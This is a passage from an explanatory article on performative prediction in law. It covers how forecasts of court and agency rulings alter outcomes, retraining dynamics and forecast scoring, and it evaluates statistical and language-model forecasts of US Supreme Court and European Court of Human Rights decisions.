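# When predictions of regulatory outcomes change the behaviour they predict

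## How a forecast of an official decision can change the decision

Courts and regulatory agencies decide whether a claim succeeds, an inventor gets a patent or a drug reaches the market, and how much capital a bank must hold. People with a stake in these decisions try to forecast them. Lawyers have always done so from experience. Statistical models now do it too, as do, more recently, large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. A forecast can change the decision because people act on it. An applicant who hears that her application will probably fail can rewrite it, file it somewhere else or give it up, and each of these changes the chance that it will be rejected.

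A *performative forecast* changes the probability of the outcome it forecasts because people act on it. It is self-fulfilling if it makes the outcome more likely and self-defeating if it makes it less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates the difference with two hospital models. A forecast that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If a model instead forecasts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, it can trigger follow-up care that prevents the return. Forecasts of court and agency decisions can have the same effects. An *adaptive institution* is a court or agency whose users or officials change their behaviour in response to forecasts of its decisions.

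### Law as prophecy and law as guide

The idea that legal knowledge consists of forecasts is much older than statistical models of courts. Its best-known statement is in *The Path of the Law* (1897) by Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., then a judge in Massachusetts, who used "the law" to mean the "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make a person suffer for doing or omitting certain things. The duty to keep a contract, for example, is only a prediction that you must pay damages if you break it. Holmes asked his audience to look at law through the eyes of a "bad man", who cares nothing for his neighbours' morals but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail.

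Holmes also said that lawyers study prophecies of what courts will do in order to advise people how to keep out of court. A client wants the forecast because he can still act on it. If enough clients follow their lawyers' advice, the cases that reach the judge will differ from the ones the lawyers learned from.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that Holmes and his followers had overlooked how people use legal rules as standards. People follow the rules, criticise others for breaking them and accept such criticism themselves, which is different from forecasting what a court will do. Hart compared a judge to the official scorer of a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but a player who calls out the score is applying the same scoring rule, not predicting the ruling. Players would be limited to prediction only in a different game, which Hart called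 "scorer's discretion", where the score is whatever the scorer chooses.

Shapiro (2006), in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, argues that the theories disagree about which motives to recognise. The bad man exists, but so does Hart's "puzzled man", who would gladly do what the law requires if someone told him what that was. Both would pay for a good forecast of a court's decision, and both might change the same clause of the same contract after reading it, so someone who sees only the filings cannot tell them apart.

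Hart conceded a good deal to those who treat law as prediction, though. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly covers a motor-car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates. In such unclear cases, he wrote, people can only predict how courts will decide and adjust their behaviour accordingly. He thought the uncertainty was especially great where a legislature sets a vague standard, such as a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work, and leaves an administrative body to define it. Much of regulation works this way, and it is where forecasts are most useful to the parties and officials have the most room to react to them.

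### Three routes from forecast to outcome

A forecast can affect an official decision by changing what the parties file, how the official decides the case, or the rules and information that officials issue for every case.

Parties have the most obvious reason to react to a forecast. They may make a *strategic adjustment*, changing a filing, a balance sheet or a choice of forum to get a better expected decision. The change may be a real improvement, such as supplying test data that earlier applicants lacked, or cosmetic, such as copying phrases that a model associates with success. Parties may also settle, withdraw or never file. These choices determine which cases are decided, a process called the *selection of disputes*. If people with weak claims drop or never file them because of a forecast, the success rate among the remaining claims rises, even if judges decide cases the same way as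 before.

Officials who see a forecast may change their decisions in response. A judge may lean towards the predicted outcome because agreement is quick and easy to defend, or she may take extra care over a case that a model has rated as hopeless. In Hart's terms, the first response is flawed because the judge is acting like a scorer who awards a run because a forecaster expected it, and who has therefore stopped applying the scoring rule. Her response would still improve the forecaster's record.

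Changes to an agency's rules, or to the information it publishes, work more slowly and also affect people who never saw a forecast. If applicants have begun tailoring their applications to a predictive model, the agency can amend its criteria. It can also publish less about how it makes decisions, so that outsiders have less information to fit a model to, or publish more, so that every applicant has the same forecast.

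These responses change the data in different ways. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish a *covariate shift*, in which the mix of incoming cases changes but the link between a case's features and its outcome stays the same, from a *concept shift*, in which the link itself changes. A wave of withdrawals can cause a covariate shift. Judges who defer to a model cause a concept shift, as does cosmetic rewriting, because a phrase that once indicated a careful applicant now indicates one who has read the model's output. A forecaster cannot tell from a falling accuracy score alone which shift has happened.

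### Can a published forecast be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. His reason, according to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), was that any forecast with enough authority would set off activity that changed the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1954 with *The Predictability of Social Events*, which studied prices, and Herbert Simon replied the same year with a study of election forecasts that move voters.

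Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which are not published and so affect nobody. Let f be the public forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and let R(f) be the outcome after everyone has reacted to it. A *self-consistent forecast* is one that is still correct after the reaction, so that R(f) = f (a fixed point of R). Because outcomes also lie between 0 and 1, the gap R(f) − f cannot be negative at f = 0 or positive at f = 1. If R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the gap must be zero for some f from 0 to 1. At least one self-consistent forecast therefore exists, whatever people's reasons for reacting.

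The argument depends entirely on the assumption that behaviour changes continuously with the forecast. This is a fair assumption for ten thousand applicants with different stakes and tolerance for risk, since one more point of risk will move only a few more of them, but it is a poor one for a single company considering a merger. Suppose the company abandons the merger whenever the forecast chance of a legal challenge is above one half, and goes ahead, and is certain to be challenged, whenever it is below. A high forecast then prevents the challenge and a low one leads to it, so no probability the forecaster announces will be accurate.

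Later economists qualified the result in other ways. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled market exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that in most self-defeating cases at least one correct prediction exists "conceptually". That qualifier matters because the theorem establishes that a correct prediction exists without showing how to find it. Finding it requires knowing R, which the forecaster is not given.

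### The performative prediction framework

Machine learning practitioners often fit a model, use it, collect the new data and fit it again. This retraining resembles a search for a forecast that stays correct after it is published, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out when it succeeds. Ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from past examples with known outcomes, assumes that future cases will come from the same source as past ones. The paper instead allows the source to depend on the model in use.

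Write θ for the settings of a model and Z for a case, which consists of its features and its outcome. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises when people live with model θ, and ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on case Z. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the cases that its own use brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z ∼ D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. In symbols, θ_PO minimises PR(θ), and θ appears twice in the quantity to be minimised, once in the loss and once in the distribution. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best available model for the cases it brings about, with those cases held fixed:

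θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z ∼ D(θ_PS).

Retraining a stable model returns the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers because the incoming data never provide evidence against the model, even though a different model might have a smaller error on the data it would produce.

Suppose an agency has always rejected 60% of a certain kind of application, and nobody has ever published a forecast. Now a forecaster shows every applicant the same probability of rejection, f. The higher f is, the more applicants repair their filings before the agency sees them, so the rejection rate becomes r(f) = 0.6 − 0.4f. A model fitted to the old records predicts a rate of 0.60, which was correct before applicants saw the forecast. Once they see it, the rate drops to 0.36. The forecaster retrains on the new records and publishes 0.36, fewer applicants repair their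 filings, and the rate rises to about 0.46.

| Round | Forecast shown to applicants | Rejection rate that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.456 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.418 |
| 4 | 0.418 | 0.433 |
| 5 | 0.433 | 0.427 |

The self-consistent forecast solves f = 0.6 − 0.4f, which gives f = 0.6/1.4, or about 0.429. Because the slope of r is −0.4, each round of retraining moves the forecast to the other side of that value, at 40% of its previous distance. The forecasts converge on 0.429 without the forecaster learning why applicants react or how strongly.

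The same procedure fails when the slope is steeper. Suppose r(f) = 0.9 − 1.2f, with a floor at zero. A self-consistent forecast still exists, at about 0.409. But a forecaster who starts at 0.40, less than one percentage point away, gets a rejection rate of 0.42, then 0.396, then 0.425, then 0.390. Each swing is a fifth larger than the last, until the forecasts alternate between 0, which leads nobody to repair, and 0.90, which leads everybody to.

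Perdomo and colleagues prove a general theorem of the same form. They call D(·) ε-sensitive if changing the model's settings by one unit moves the distribution of cases by at most ε, measured by the earth mover's distance (roughly, how much probability has to move and how far). Retraining converges on a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum and β measures how fast its gradient can change. For squared error in the applicants' example, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the slope has an absolute value below 1. They also show that retraining can fail to converge above the limit.

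In a credit-scoring simulation, borrowers changed features such as their number of open credit lines to lower their predicted risk. With repeated retraining, the model settled within a few rounds when borrowers reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly. The borrowers' records were real, but a formula generated their reactions, so the simulation supports the mathematics without showing how strongly people react to predictions in any actual bank, court or agency.

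A stable forecast need not be the one with the smallest error. Suppose the error in each of the agency's cases is (y − f)², where f is the forecast probability of rejection and y is 1 for a rejection and 0 for an approval. The stable forecast of 0.429 has an average error of 0.2449. A forecast of 0.444 has a slightly lower average error, 0.2444, even though it overstates the risk, since the rejection rate that follows it is 0.422. The higher forecast leads a few more applicants to make repairs, which moves the rejection rate further from one half and makes the outcomes a little easier to predict.

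The gap between the stable forecast, which matches the win rate it produces, and the forecast with the least error is wider when forecasts are self-fulfilling. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin whose bias grows with the forecast. In one version, a strong case wins 70% of the time before anyone publishes a forecast. The stable forecast is 75%, while the forecast with the least error is 83%, and publishing the latter raises the win rate to about 77%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk, the expected error after a forecast has affected outcomes. Learning fits the forecast to the cases as they stand, while steering changes the cases so that they are easier to fit. A score that does not separate the two rewards manipulation.

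A forecast can also be made solely to change the outcome it predicts. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) gives the example of American school districts that forecast which pupils will fail to graduate so that teachers can help them. When the help works, the forecast looks wrong. The paper covers cases where the forecast affects a person's outcome but not their recorded features. This fits an official who reads a forecast about a finished file but, as Kim and Perdomo acknowledge, not applicants who rewrite the file.

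Even the broader 2020 framework, which allows people to react to a model in any way, requires that the same model always produce the same distribution of cases. One of the routes breaks that condition, because the agency responds to a forecast by rewriting its criteria. If the old forecast were published again under the new criteria, r(f) would be different, and a forecaster who had gradually reached 0.429 would have to start over.

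### Measuring how good a forecast is

Forecasters of courts and agencies mostly report accuracy, the share of outcomes they predicted correctly. That share depends on whether one counts cases or votes. Suppose a forecaster predicts that all nine judges on a court will vote to reverse a judgment, and the court reverses it by five votes to four. Her *case-level accuracy* is 100%, because she predicted the right outcome, and her *vote-level accuracy* is five out of nine, or 56%.

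An accuracy figure also means little without something to compare it with. The usual comparison is a *base-rate forecast*, which either predicts the most common outcome every time or gives each case the outcome's historical frequency as its probability. If an agency rejects 70% of applications, someone who has read none of them can predict rejection every time and be right 70% of the time. A model with 74% accuracy is four percentage points better than that.

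Two further measures apply to forecasts stated as probabilities. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 50 applications a 70% chance of rejection, the agency will reject about 35 of them. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the agency rejects the application and 0 if it does not. This is the same squared error as in the example above, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the application is rejected and 0.81 if it is not.

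Calibration, accuracy and the Brier score can rank forecasters differently. For example, two forecasters might predict rejections at the agency that rejects 70 in 100 applications. The first gives every application a 0.7 chance of rejection. The second sorts the applications into two halves, gives 0.9 to one half and 0.5 to the other, and is right about both frequencies. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and both are 70% accurate, because the second is right 90% of the time on one half and only 50% of the time on the other. But the second has the better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21, and her forecasts are much more useful to an applicant.

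These numbers usually come from a *backtest*, a test on past cases whose outcomes are already known. A backtest on cases from before anyone saw the forecasts cannot measure how people react to them. In the example of the applicants who repair their filings, the forecast of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated on the old records and has a Brier score of 0.24. Once applicants see the forecast, it is 24 percentage points too high, its Brier score rises to 0.288, and the accuracy of always predicting rejection falls from 60% to 36%. The scores get worse even though the model has not changed and the applicants have benefited from seeing its forecast.

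In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can be calibrated on the cases that arise after publication, without the continuity that the argument of the 1950s needed. In the merger example, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.51. A challenge would then follow half the time, matching the average forecast of one half. But Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can pass very strict calibration tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

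In the extreme case, officials simply follow the model and reject each applicant with the probability it forecasts. Every possible forecast is then self-consistent and calibrated. A forecaster who gives every applicant a 0.5 probability of rejection gets a Brier score of 0.25, the worst possible in this case. One who forecasts certain rejection for every applicant gets a perfect score of 0, because the officials then reject them all.

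## Forecasting the US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court has the longest record of tested forecasts of any court, and its decisions are among the easiest to score. All nine justices normally hear each case, and the Court publishes each justice's vote. The petitioner, the side that lost in the court below, asks the justices to reverse that court's judgment. Researchers can therefore score nearly every case as either a reversal, which is a win for the petitioner, or an affirmance, which is a loss.

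The Supreme Court is much more likely to reverse a judgment than to affirm it. The justices choose the fifty or sixty cases they hear each term, and they have little reason to choose one they already think was decided correctly. In *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, Feldman (2026) puts the petitioners' historical success rate at at least 66%. In the 2024 term (October 2024 to summer 2025), they won 73% of the time. Any model of the Court therefore has to beat the base-rate forecast, which is to predict reversal every time.

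### Forecasts before language models

Political scientists were looking for patterns in the justices' votes by the 1940s. In the best-known early test, reported by Theodore Ruger and three colleagues in 2004, a statistical model and a panel of experts competed to forecast the outcomes of the 2002 term's cases. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) recounts that the model used only six facts about a case: the appeals court it came from, its subject, the type of petitioner, the type of opponent, whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner claimed that something was unconstitutional. The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, each of whom forecast only cases in their own field. They made their forecasts before oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question the lawyers for both sides, so they had roughly the same information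 as the model.

The model and the experts each predicted 67% or 68% of the justices' individual votes correctly. But the model predicted 75% of case outcomes correctly, compared with 59% for individual experts. Using the experts' majority prediction for each case raised their accuracy to 66%.

The experts predicted votes as accurately as the model did, so their mistakes must have fallen on the votes that decided cases more often than the model's did. Even when pooled, their forecasts were no more accurate than always predicting reversal would have been in the past.

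In 2017, Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman forecast the Court's decisions from 1816 to 2015. They used a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and forecast each term using only earlier terms. The model got about 72% of votes and 70% of cases right. But its inputs included the date of the decision, which is unknown while a case is pending. The date is informative because a divided Court may take longer to rule. Using it is a mild form of *outcome leakage*, where a model's input contains information that was available only after the decision or that someone wrote to justify it. When Stiglitz refitted the model to the 2024 term, it got 75% of cases right. With only the information available at the time of argument, it got 73%, the same as always predicting reversal.

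An earlier model by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo scored higher, predicting 83% of votes correctly, but its inputs revealed much more about the outcome. According to *DRAssist* (2025), a paper on language models in dispute resolution, the model predicted each justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case. This is a good way to study how the justices' votes are related, but it cannot help a litigant, who learns all nine votes at the same time.

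Leakage can also come from how researchers divide their data. In a 2019 paper, Aaron Kaufman and colleagues reported that their model, which included information from oral argument, correctly predicted 74% of cases from 2005 to 2015. They assigned cases randomly to training and test sets, so the model could learn from some of a term's cases before predicting the rest. Stiglitz objects that cases in the same term share a political climate and a mood among the justices, which a forecaster could not have learned from that term's decisions before the term began.

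Human forecasters have since improved on the experts of 2002. In 2009 Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, a free online league in which anyone can predict the justices' votes. In *Justice Alito*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he recounts the league's history and reports that the best players have predicted up to 85% of cases correctly. That figure slightly overstates their skill, since in a large league someone will have a lucky year. The crowd predicted 76% of cases and about 80% of votes correctly in the 2024 term. Unlike the experts of 2002, its members can read press coverage of the argument and revise their predictions until just before the Court rules.

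Blackman also thinks the Court has become more predictable since he started, because new appointments have left fewer votes in doubt. If he is right, a score from 2002 cannot be compared directly with one from 2024, because the later forecaster had an easier task.

### A language model trained on the justices

Stiglitz, of Cornell University, avoided the problem by running old and new methods on a single term. He built his forecaster by further training Llama 3.1, an openly available language model with 70 billion parameters, on the cases of the 2010 to 2023 terms. For each case he collected the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument. He used other language models to extract features such as the legal stakes and how often each justice questioned or interrupted each side. He left out press commentary and the date of the decision.

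The model estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse. A simulation then draws the nine votes ten thousand times, accounting for the justices' tendency to vote together. The forecast probability of reversal is the share of draws in which a majority votes to reverse.

Stiglitz tested the model on the 56 cases and 501 votes of the 2024 term, none of which he had used in training. He also refitted the older models to the same term, slightly simplifying the 2004 model.

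| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict reversal | 65% | 73% |
| Six-fact model of 2004, refitted | 68% | 72% |
| Random forest of 2017, refitted, without later information | 68% | 73% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | about 80% | 76% |
| Stiglitz, without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Stiglitz, full model | 74% | 82% |

The full model predicted five more cases correctly than a forecaster who always predicted reversal. The Court reversed in 41 cases and affirmed in 15. The model's lead comes entirely from the nine cases in which it predicted that the Court would affirm, where it was right seven times and wrong twice. In the other 47 it predicted reversal. If each of the nine forecasts had been a coin toss, the model would have got seven or more right about 9% of the time. That is encouraging, but luck could still explain the lead. The model also missed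 eight of the 15 affirmances, including five of the six unanimous ones.

The comparison with the crowd is no more certain. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.051 for p = 0.82 and n = 56. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or 10 percentage points, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 92%. That range includes both the crowd's 76% and the 73% for always predicting reversal. Even if the crowd's 76% is treated as exact, it would take almost 160 cases, or nearly three terms, to shrink the margin to the six-point gap between the model and the crowd. Stiglitz himself cautions that estimates from so few cases are noisy. The crowd was clearly more accurate than the model on individual votes.

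The model's probabilities contain more information than its yes-or-no predictions, and Stiglitz appears to be the first to report how well calibrated such forecasts of the Court are. He sorted the vote forecasts into ten bands by stated probability and compared the probabilities in each band with how often the justices actually voted to reverse. The average gap was about six percentage points. There were fewer case forecasts, so he could use only three bands, and the average gap was nine points. The model was right in every case it forecast with at least 75% confidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would normally get some of those cases wrong, so the model was, if anything, too cautious in its most confident forecasts.

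The model's Brier score was 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. Stiglitz compares the score for votes with 0.35, the score of a forecaster who is certain of reversal every time. A forecaster who knew the Court's record would not be certain. Giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal scores 0.23, and giving every case a 73% chance scores 0.20. Compared with these base-rate forecasts, the model reduces the error by about a quarter for votes and a fifth for cases. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than the halving implied by Stiglitz's comparison.

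### What oral argument adds

The table includes results for a second version of the model, which Stiglitz trained on the same cases without any information about oral argument. Its vote-level accuracy fell from 74% to 70%, and its case-level accuracy from 82% to 71%. It still had the lower court's decision and all the briefs, but it predicted only 40 cases correctly, one fewer than always predicting reversal would have. The two older models, refitted without later information, did no better. This bears directly on whether anyone can use the forecasts, because in this term no algorithm in the comparison beat the base rate at predicting winners before oral argument.

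The hearing helps because justices often reveal which way they lean by pressing one side's lawyer hard. In an article published shortly after he became Chief Justice in 2005, John Roberts looked at 28 cases and found that the side asked more questions lost 86% of the time. The transcripts raised the model's accuracy by ten points or more for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but made almost no difference for Justices Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh. Without the transcripts, the model predicted Gorsuch's votes correctly only about 55% of the time.

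Stiglitz also finds that the hearing helps forecast cases on some subjects, such as criminal procedure and free speech, but not others, such as economic regulation. There are only 56 cases, so the evidence for these differences is weak.

By the time of oral argument, the parties have filed their briefs and can no longer choose a different case to bring. They can still settle, but most of their chances to adjust strategy have passed. The justices usually take a first vote within days of the argument. A litigant who wants to know her chances while she can still improve them has to rely on a forecast made before argument. The evidence from the 2024 term suggests that such a forecast picks winners about as accurately as the base rate.

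### Predicting the usual split

The model did best when the justices divided in the usual way. It predicted 86% of votes correctly in cases that ended six to three, against 75% in unanimous cases and 66% in cases that ended seven to two. It correctly predicted 90% of the cases that the Court decided in June, when the most controversial rulings tend to appear, but only 67% of those from March to May. Stiglitz concludes that many of the June cases are controversial but not hard to predict, because they divide the justices along familiar ideological lines.

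The model's mistakes support the same conclusion. In *Thompson v. United States*, the Court had to decide whether a law against "false" statements also covered statements that were misleading but true. The model predicted that Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, probably because they seldom side with criminal defendants, but both voted to reverse it. Stiglitz suggests that their commitment to the literal text of statutes outweighed their usual sympathies, and that the model had learned more about their ideology than about their legal method.

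General-purpose language models show the same tendency. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) on every argued case of the 2025 term. They conclude that the usual accuracy measures overstated the models' ability, because much of their success in predicting individual votes reflected the Court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

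Alignment can inflate a forecaster's score. Republican presidents appointed six of the current justices and Democratic presidents three. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing else about the justices and predicts a split along those lines in every case. If the Court does divide that way, and he correctly predicts which side each group favours, he gets all nine votes right. If the Court rules unanimously for the side he gave to the six, he was wrong to predict a split but still gets six of the nine votes right, or 67%. That is about what the models of 2004 and 2017 achieved in the 2024 term.

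Someone deciding whether to appeal needs a forecast that distinguishes her case from others with the same political slant. Vote-level accuracy does not measure whether a model can do this. A better test would compare each model with a simple rule based on ideology, as well as one that always predicts reversal. Feldman sets up such a comparison for the 56 signed decisions and 495 votes of the 2025 term, using the justices' ideological scores and the pattern of their questions as rival predictors.

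A further problem with testing language models on past terms is that their training data may include the outcomes. Amit Haim and colleagues (2026) prompted several general-purpose models, without special training, to forecast the 2023 term. According to Stiglitz, the models predicted between 76% and 82% of cases correctly, slightly below the human crowd for that term. If a model's training data run past the end of the term in summer 2024, they may include the opinions or news reports of the decisions, and the model could recall an outcome while appearing to forecast it.

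Llama 3.1 is less likely to have been trained on the outcomes in Stiglitz's test, because Meta released it in July 2024, before his test term began. But he used other language models to extract the features of each case. If any of those had been trained on later data, their summaries could have contained hints of the outcome.

The National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) published forecasts for *Chatrie v. United States* before the Court decided it. The case concerned police use of Google location records to find out who had been near a bank robbery. Three commercial AI products for lawyers, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, received the same briefs and argument transcript. All three forecast that the Court would reverse, two by five votes to four and one by seven to two, although 14 of the 15 appeals judges had voted to affirm.

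Feldman notes that after the argument, the Associated Press thought the Court was inclined to allow the warrants. The justices instead held, by six votes to three, that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search under the Fourth Amendment. All three products had predicted that the majority would take this view. As The National Law Review stresses, one run on one case cannot show that a product is reliable, and a forecaster using base rates would also have predicted reversal.

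### Who reacts to the forecasts

None of this research examined whether anybody acted on a forecast, and much of it could not have, because the cases had already been decided. Stiglitz's 82%, for example, comes from a backtest on a finished term. Language models' forecasts of pending cases are now public too. Stiglitz posts his on a research website, and Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited people to compete with models that *The Economist* used to forecast the 2025 term. The only evidence about reactions to forecasts is one lawyer's account of his preparation and some remarks by two justices. This evidence shows that people at the Court use AI forecasts or worry about them, but not that a forecast has changed a decision.

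The lawyer Neal Katyal argued against President Trump's tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The justices had to decide whether a statute on economic emergencies allowed the president to impose them. They heard the case on 5 November 2025 and ruled against the tariffs, six to three, in February 2026. Katyal later said in a TED Talk that he had prepared with "Harvey", a system he had spent a year building with a legal AI company. He said he had trained it on every question the justices had asked in 25 years and everything they had written. By his account, it predicted many of the questions he faced, some almost word for word, and found an "escape route" by which Chief Justice Roberts could vote against the tariffs while protecting the Court as an institution.

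Greil (2026), in *Some Technical Questions About SCOTUS AI*, asks what exactly the system predicted. Greil teaches law at the University of Texas and knows the technical problems because he has built a rival tool for preparing appellate arguments. His most basic complaint is that Katyal did not say how many questions Harvey predicted or how many of them came up. A system that generates five hundred questions will anticipate nearly everything a justice might ask, so a list of its successes is little evidence of its skill. Katyal did mention that Harvey missed one question Justice Barrett asked.

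Greil also looks at what the system could have read before it made its predictions. Katyal said that, a month before the argument, Harvey told him to expect a question from Barrett about licence fees. By then the appeals court had discussed a precedent on the subject, and the government had tried to distinguish it in a brief filed on 19 September. Anyone who had read those two documents could have predicted the question. Several justices pursued the point, not only Barrett, and the word "license", in one form or another, came up more than a hundred times in the hearing.

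The claim about Chief Justice Roberts is even weaker. Katyal did not show any question from Roberts that Harvey had predicted. Greil points out that Roberts's opinion closely followed the reasoning of a district judge in the same litigation, who had in turn followed a motion by the companies challenging the tariffs. A different team of lawyers wrote that motion, and its argument was in the court file before Harvey produced it.

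It is also unclear what Katyal meant by training. Greil estimates that 25 years of opinions and transcripts come to about 120 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, while the leading public models could take in about a million at a time. Harvey may have searched the archive for passages resembling the issue at hand. A simple search finds examples of what a justice has asked but doesn't measure how typical they are. Or the company may have fine-tuned a model, adjusting its internal settings on thousands of past questions. Fine-tuning is closer to what most listeners would understand by training, and would have taken much more work. A lawyer deciding how far to trust a predicted question would want to know which method Harvey used.

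Even if everything Katyal said is accurate, it doesn't show that Harvey's private forecast changed the decision. He used it to prepare better answers, as lawyers have always done with practice hearings in which colleagues play the justices. Nobody knows how the justices would have voted if he had prepared without Harvey. Even without the Chief Justice, the challengers would have won five to four, so Harvey's escape route could have decided the case only if it had also changed a second justice's vote.

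The effect on future hearings may be easier to detect. Blackman, of the Volokh Conspiracy, believes many lawyers already use AI to generate likely questions, though they may not admit it. If this becomes routine on both sides, lawyers will have rehearsed answers to more of the justices' questions, and the justices may start asking different ones. The advantage of Stiglitz's model comes from the link between a justice's questions and her vote. The model learned that link from hearings between 2010 and 2024, when few if any lawyers had prepared this way.

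A forecast can also keep a case from reaching the Court. Stiglitz, who uses his model to test which disputes get litigated, gives the example of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools. Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, doubted that a majority of the justices was ready to overturn the precedent that allowed segregation. A model trained on the Court's past decisions would probably have forecast that he would lose, but he went ahead. If he had waited because of such a forecast, the precedent would have stood for longer, and no decision would have shown that the forecast was wrong.

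Judges might also react to predictions, and Chief Justice Roberts has said that he worries about this. In an interview at Rice University in March 2026, he suggested that judges would need a "great deal of courage" to disagree with an AI's output (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Other Comments From Chief Justice Roberts*, 2026). Stiglitz takes the remark seriously and fears that judges who defer to models trained on past decisions will let legal doctrine stagnate. Roberts did not say that he or any other judge had yet felt pressure to agree with an AI.

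Justice Alito raised the subject from the bench later in the same term, in the arbitration case *Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties*. One of the lawyers arguing was Adam Unikowsky, who is known for his experiments with Anthropic's model Claude. Lawfare's *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026) describes one from July 2025, in which Unikowsky gave Claude the briefs from a case he had argued and had it answer the justices' actual questions. He concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average advocate. Alito asked him, "Do you think we should ask Claude to decide this case?", and the transcript records laughter. Unikowsky said no, and that he would adhere to the wise judgment of the Court.

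The exchange shows that at least one justice knew about the experiments. It is not evidence that any justice has consulted a model about a pending case, and the joke was about letting Claude decide, not asking it how the Court will vote. Blackman expects the main effect to be that the lawyers become more reluctant to say they use AI. If so, it will be harder to find out which of them are acting on its forecasts.

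## Predicting human rights and employment rulings from written judgments

The US Supreme Court publishes the parties' briefs before it rules, so researchers can test a model on documents that a forecaster would have had. Most other courts publish only the judgment, which a judge writes after deciding the case, and most research on predicting courts uses the judgment as the model's input. Reported accuracies are often above 80% and sometimes above 95%, but many of them do not measure forecasting because the text that the model reads already contains traces of the result, a problem called outcome leakage.

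### The Strasbourg model of 2016

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) trained a model to tell violations from non-violations by the words in the judgment. They used 584 cases on three rights: freedom from torture and inhuman treatment (250 cases), a fair trial (80), and respect for private and family life (254). Each set had equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so a random guess would be right half the time. The model gave each phrase a weight for or against a violation and added up the weights.

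Strasbourg judgments have a standard layout. Aletras and colleagues left out the final section, which announces the result, and tested how well each of the others predicted it. The most useful was the "circumstances" section, which covers the applicant's story and what happened in the national courts, with an average accuracy of 76%. Adding groups of related words raised this to 79%. The section on legal arguments gave only 62%, partly because many of the judgments had no such section.

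The university announcement, *AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016), called the method of Aletras and colleagues the first to predict the outcomes of a major international court. Their paper was more careful, explaining that they used judgments as a stand-in because they had no access to the applications and briefs. They acknowledged that the Court writes the circumstances section of each judgment, and that the section's wording might be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome". But they thought the problem was limited, because the Court takes most of its facts from national courts, has to appear impartial, and describes events in a way the parties seldom dispute.

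These are good reasons to think the Court's account is fair. But a fair account can still reveal the result, because the judges choose which details to include after they know which ones mattered.

The model's 79% accuracy was also measured on a balanced sample, with violations in half the cases, which doesn't reflect the odds that applicants face. In 2015 the Court gave 891 judgments on the merits and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications, most of which never appear in the database that Aletras and colleagues used. The chance of winning is therefore far below one half for someone who has not yet applied, but above one half for someone whose case reaches judgment, since the Court usually finds a violation.

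### Three tasks called prediction

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020), in *Using machine learning*, extended the approach to nine articles of the Convention. They also corrected an error in the earlier data, in which the input still included some of the Court's arguments that referred to the outcome. Accuracy averaged 75%, but fell to between 58% and 68% when they trained the model on earlier years and tested it on later ones.

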